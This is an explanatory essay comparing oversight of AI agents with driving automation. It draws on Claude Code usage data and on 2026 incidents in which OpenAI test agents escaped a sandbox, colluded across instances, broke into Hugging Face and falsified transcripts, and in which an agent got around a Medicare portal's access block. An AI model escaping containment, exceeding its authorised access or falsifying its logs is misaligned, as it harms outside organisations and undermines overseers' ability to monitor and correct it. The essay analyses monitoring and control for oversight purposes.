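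Their Level 5 differs more from driving. Passengers in an SAE Level 4 car can sleep, but the observer of a Level 5 agent has to supervise it by reading the logs and deciding when to use the off-switch, which is the observer's only control. An agent that meets an obstacle tries other solutions until one works, whereas a car at the edge of its design domain is supposed to stop or hand over control.

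Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. Testers first run the agent without help, then gradually increase a user's involvement until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate determines the level. The test does not measure whether anyone would notice if the agent failed.

### What users approve and when they interrupt

The best data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Some of the Claude Code results come from samples of 500,000 sessions.

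At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. They could also interrupt a turn, which is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

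Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though the figures allow other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In 32% of interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much.

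The interruption rate also does not measure how many errors users missed. To count those, researchers need errors they already know about, as in the flight simulator study of automation complacency.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and does so more often than users interrupt it. It stops more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops are useful in the same way as a car's takeover request if the questions come at the right moments, but Anthropic says they may not.

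Among the customers' agents, 80% of actions appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Human involvement was less common on highly complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in a sample of just under a million.

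These percentages are rough, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic could not see whole tasks on its customers' systems, and some of the actions were probably tests. Nearly half of all the actions were software engineering, where people can check work by running the code. A user might find it harder to spot a mistake in a legal document.

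### Approving each step or watching for trouble

A user who approves each step works at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A user who watches is closer to level 6, where the computer acts unless the person stops it in time. The difference matters most for irreversible actions, such as a deletion that an approver could prevent but someone watching may see only after it has happened.

Approval also removes the time pressure that makes takeovers so difficult in cars, which may be travelling at 130 km/h. An agent can usually wait an hour for an answer.

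Approving every action takes up the user's time. If an agent takes 300 actions to finish a task and the user spends ten seconds checking each one, the checks take 50 minutes. At two seconds each they take ten minutes, but the user is probably no longer reading. A user who approves steps one by one can also miss a problem that is visible only in the sequence. Reading a customer list and sending an email may each be reasonable, but together they could leak the list.

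Watching an agent work makes it easier to see where the work is going, but it takes sustained attention, which Mackworth found declines within half an hour. Most Claude Code turns are too short for this to matter, since the median is about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, nearly twice as long as in the previous autumn. Most people will probably do something else and come back rather than read a log for that long.

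Anthropic argues that regulators should look at whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that ask for less approval, but the argument is sound, because a person who clicks "yes" 300 times provides little protection. Relying on monitoring works only if somebody is watching and would recognise a problem.

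### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents built on its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial products use, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for information that would help them pass the test.

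In this case the environment did not stay closed. Feng and colleagues had suggested that a closed environment might justify developing a Level 5 agent, since the agent's actions could not affect the outside world.

In its technical report, OpenAI gives the following dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents in a training run exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
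| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity in the research network; on-call staff trace it to a security test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut the service down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
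| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved, and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source of the Hugging Face break-in nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face made it public. The alert that led OpenAI to this finding was about its own systems, not Hugging Face's.

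The failure to act on the earlier alerts is harder to explain, because staff had noticed a problem three times before the attack. On 27 June the monitoring worked, but the people who responded let the test continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents in early July. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

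OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at the company investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner.

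The incident shows how a developer with security staff and monitoring tools can lose track of its own agents. It is not good evidence of how often OpenAI's commercial products would break into other systems. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its usual product instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to do so during the same kind of test, though these results are preliminary and come from the company itself.

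### The Medicare portal

An earlier incident went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent found a way around the block after the portal refused it access to certain information.

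Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on documents the Australian government later released to parliament. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until a routine check of the inbox almost 36 hours later. Agency staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the incident on 24 September, Australian time.

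| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| First to identify it | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from first access to notice from OpenAI | 9 days | 83 days |

OpenAI took about 54 of the 83 days to record the incident, which was a failure of monitoring, and the other 29 to tell anyone in Australia, which was a failure to respond. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese criticised OpenAI for the late notice but also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the access.

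The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The long delay is still worrying, because OpenAI found the June incident only through a review it began after the attack on Hugging Face, and might not have found it otherwise.

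### How far the comparison with cars holds

The user of an agent often cannot keep up with what it does, whereas a driver supervising a car sees the road in real time. The agents in the July incident exchanged their 70,000 messages in about five days, or roughly one every six or seven seconds. Someone who needed ten seconds to read each message would have fallen further behind every hour, even without checking anything else the agents did. METR later had so much material to analyse that it relied heavily on AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

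The logs may also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A person who monitors an agent through its logs, like the observer at Feng's Level 5, needs logs that the agent can't alter.

Agents also have no agreed operational design domain. A carmaker can restrict a feature to motorways in dry weather, but an agent with a web browser can reach millions of sites, and an action that is harmless on one may be a serious mistake on another. The closest equivalent is the "autonomy certificate" proposed by Feng and colleagues. An independent body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. A new tool or a different environment would invalidate the certificate.

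Such limits would help only if the agent stayed within them. The main worry with a Level 3 car is that it will fail to detect the edge of its domain, but METR describes agents that recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Detecting the boundary better would not have solved this, so something other than the agent has to enforce the boundary.

### Stopping an agent

In some ways, an agent is easier to stop than a car. A stopped car can be hit from behind, but an agent drafting a document can pause without losing the draft. This fits Bainbridge's advice that a machine should shut itself down where stopping is simple and causes little loss.

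Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. A user cannot recall an email that someone has read, or restore a deleted file without a backup. Stopping halfway can be worse than finishing. If an agent has cancelled a flight and not yet booked the replacement, switching it off leaves the traveller without a seat. Feng and colleagues require an emergency off-switch at Level 5, but they list as an open question what should happen after someone uses it.

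OpenAI's response in July shows how much work stopping agents can involve. On 20 July, besides halting the tests, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. On 23 July, the company reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. Material left over from the earlier activity was also dangerous, because agents using a different model had used it to regain administrator access on 19 July.

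To bring an agent to a minimal risk condition, someone would therefore have to stop it and also withdraw its access, find out what it had changed, and reverse the changes where possible. Developers have no standard definition of this condition, and the right one depends on the task.

### Monitoring, permissions and reversible actions

Developers reply that software can do some of the monitoring. OpenAI is extending its use of automated monitors that check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. Staff who can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a system that would stop a test automatically if nobody responded to the page, much as a Level 3 car stops when its driver ignores a takeover request.

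According to OpenAI, this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company designed the test of its monitor after it knew what to look for. The response would also have depended on people, and staff had already decided on 27 June to let a test continue. Agents can also do a lot in thirty minutes. At the average rate in July, they would have exchanged about 280 messages in that time.

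False alarms are another difficulty. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in a million, it would raise 1,000 false alarms in a billion runs. Staff who had dismissed hundreds of them might well dismiss a real alarm.

In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would replace user approval as the default on most of its individual and team plans. The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones, in which case Claude looks for another way to do the task. Anthropic says the check caught more dangerous commands in its tests than human reviewers did. That is believable, given how easily people stop reading requests, but independent tests would be more convincing. The check also has to cover whatever the agent tries after a block, since the agent in the Medicare incident found a way around one.

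A second model can serve as the independent detector that the car in the plywood example lacked. It helps less if it is similar to the first model, because the two may make the same mistake.

Restricted permissions limit the harm an agent can do even when nobody detects its error. An agent with read-only access to a folder cannot delete the files, whatever it misunderstands. After July, OpenAI barred high-risk tests from direct internet access and added separate layers of network controls, so that one weakness would no longer be enough for an agent to escape. But an agent with few permissions can do less work, and users will be tempted to grant more.

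Developers can also make more actions reversible. A deleted file can go to a recycle bin, and an email can wait ten minutes before it leaves the outbox. This gives people time to catch mistakes by an agent that works faster than they can check, and it is probably the most useful change for ordinary office work. It does not help once an agent has sent private information outside the organization, because nobody can make the recipient give back every copy.
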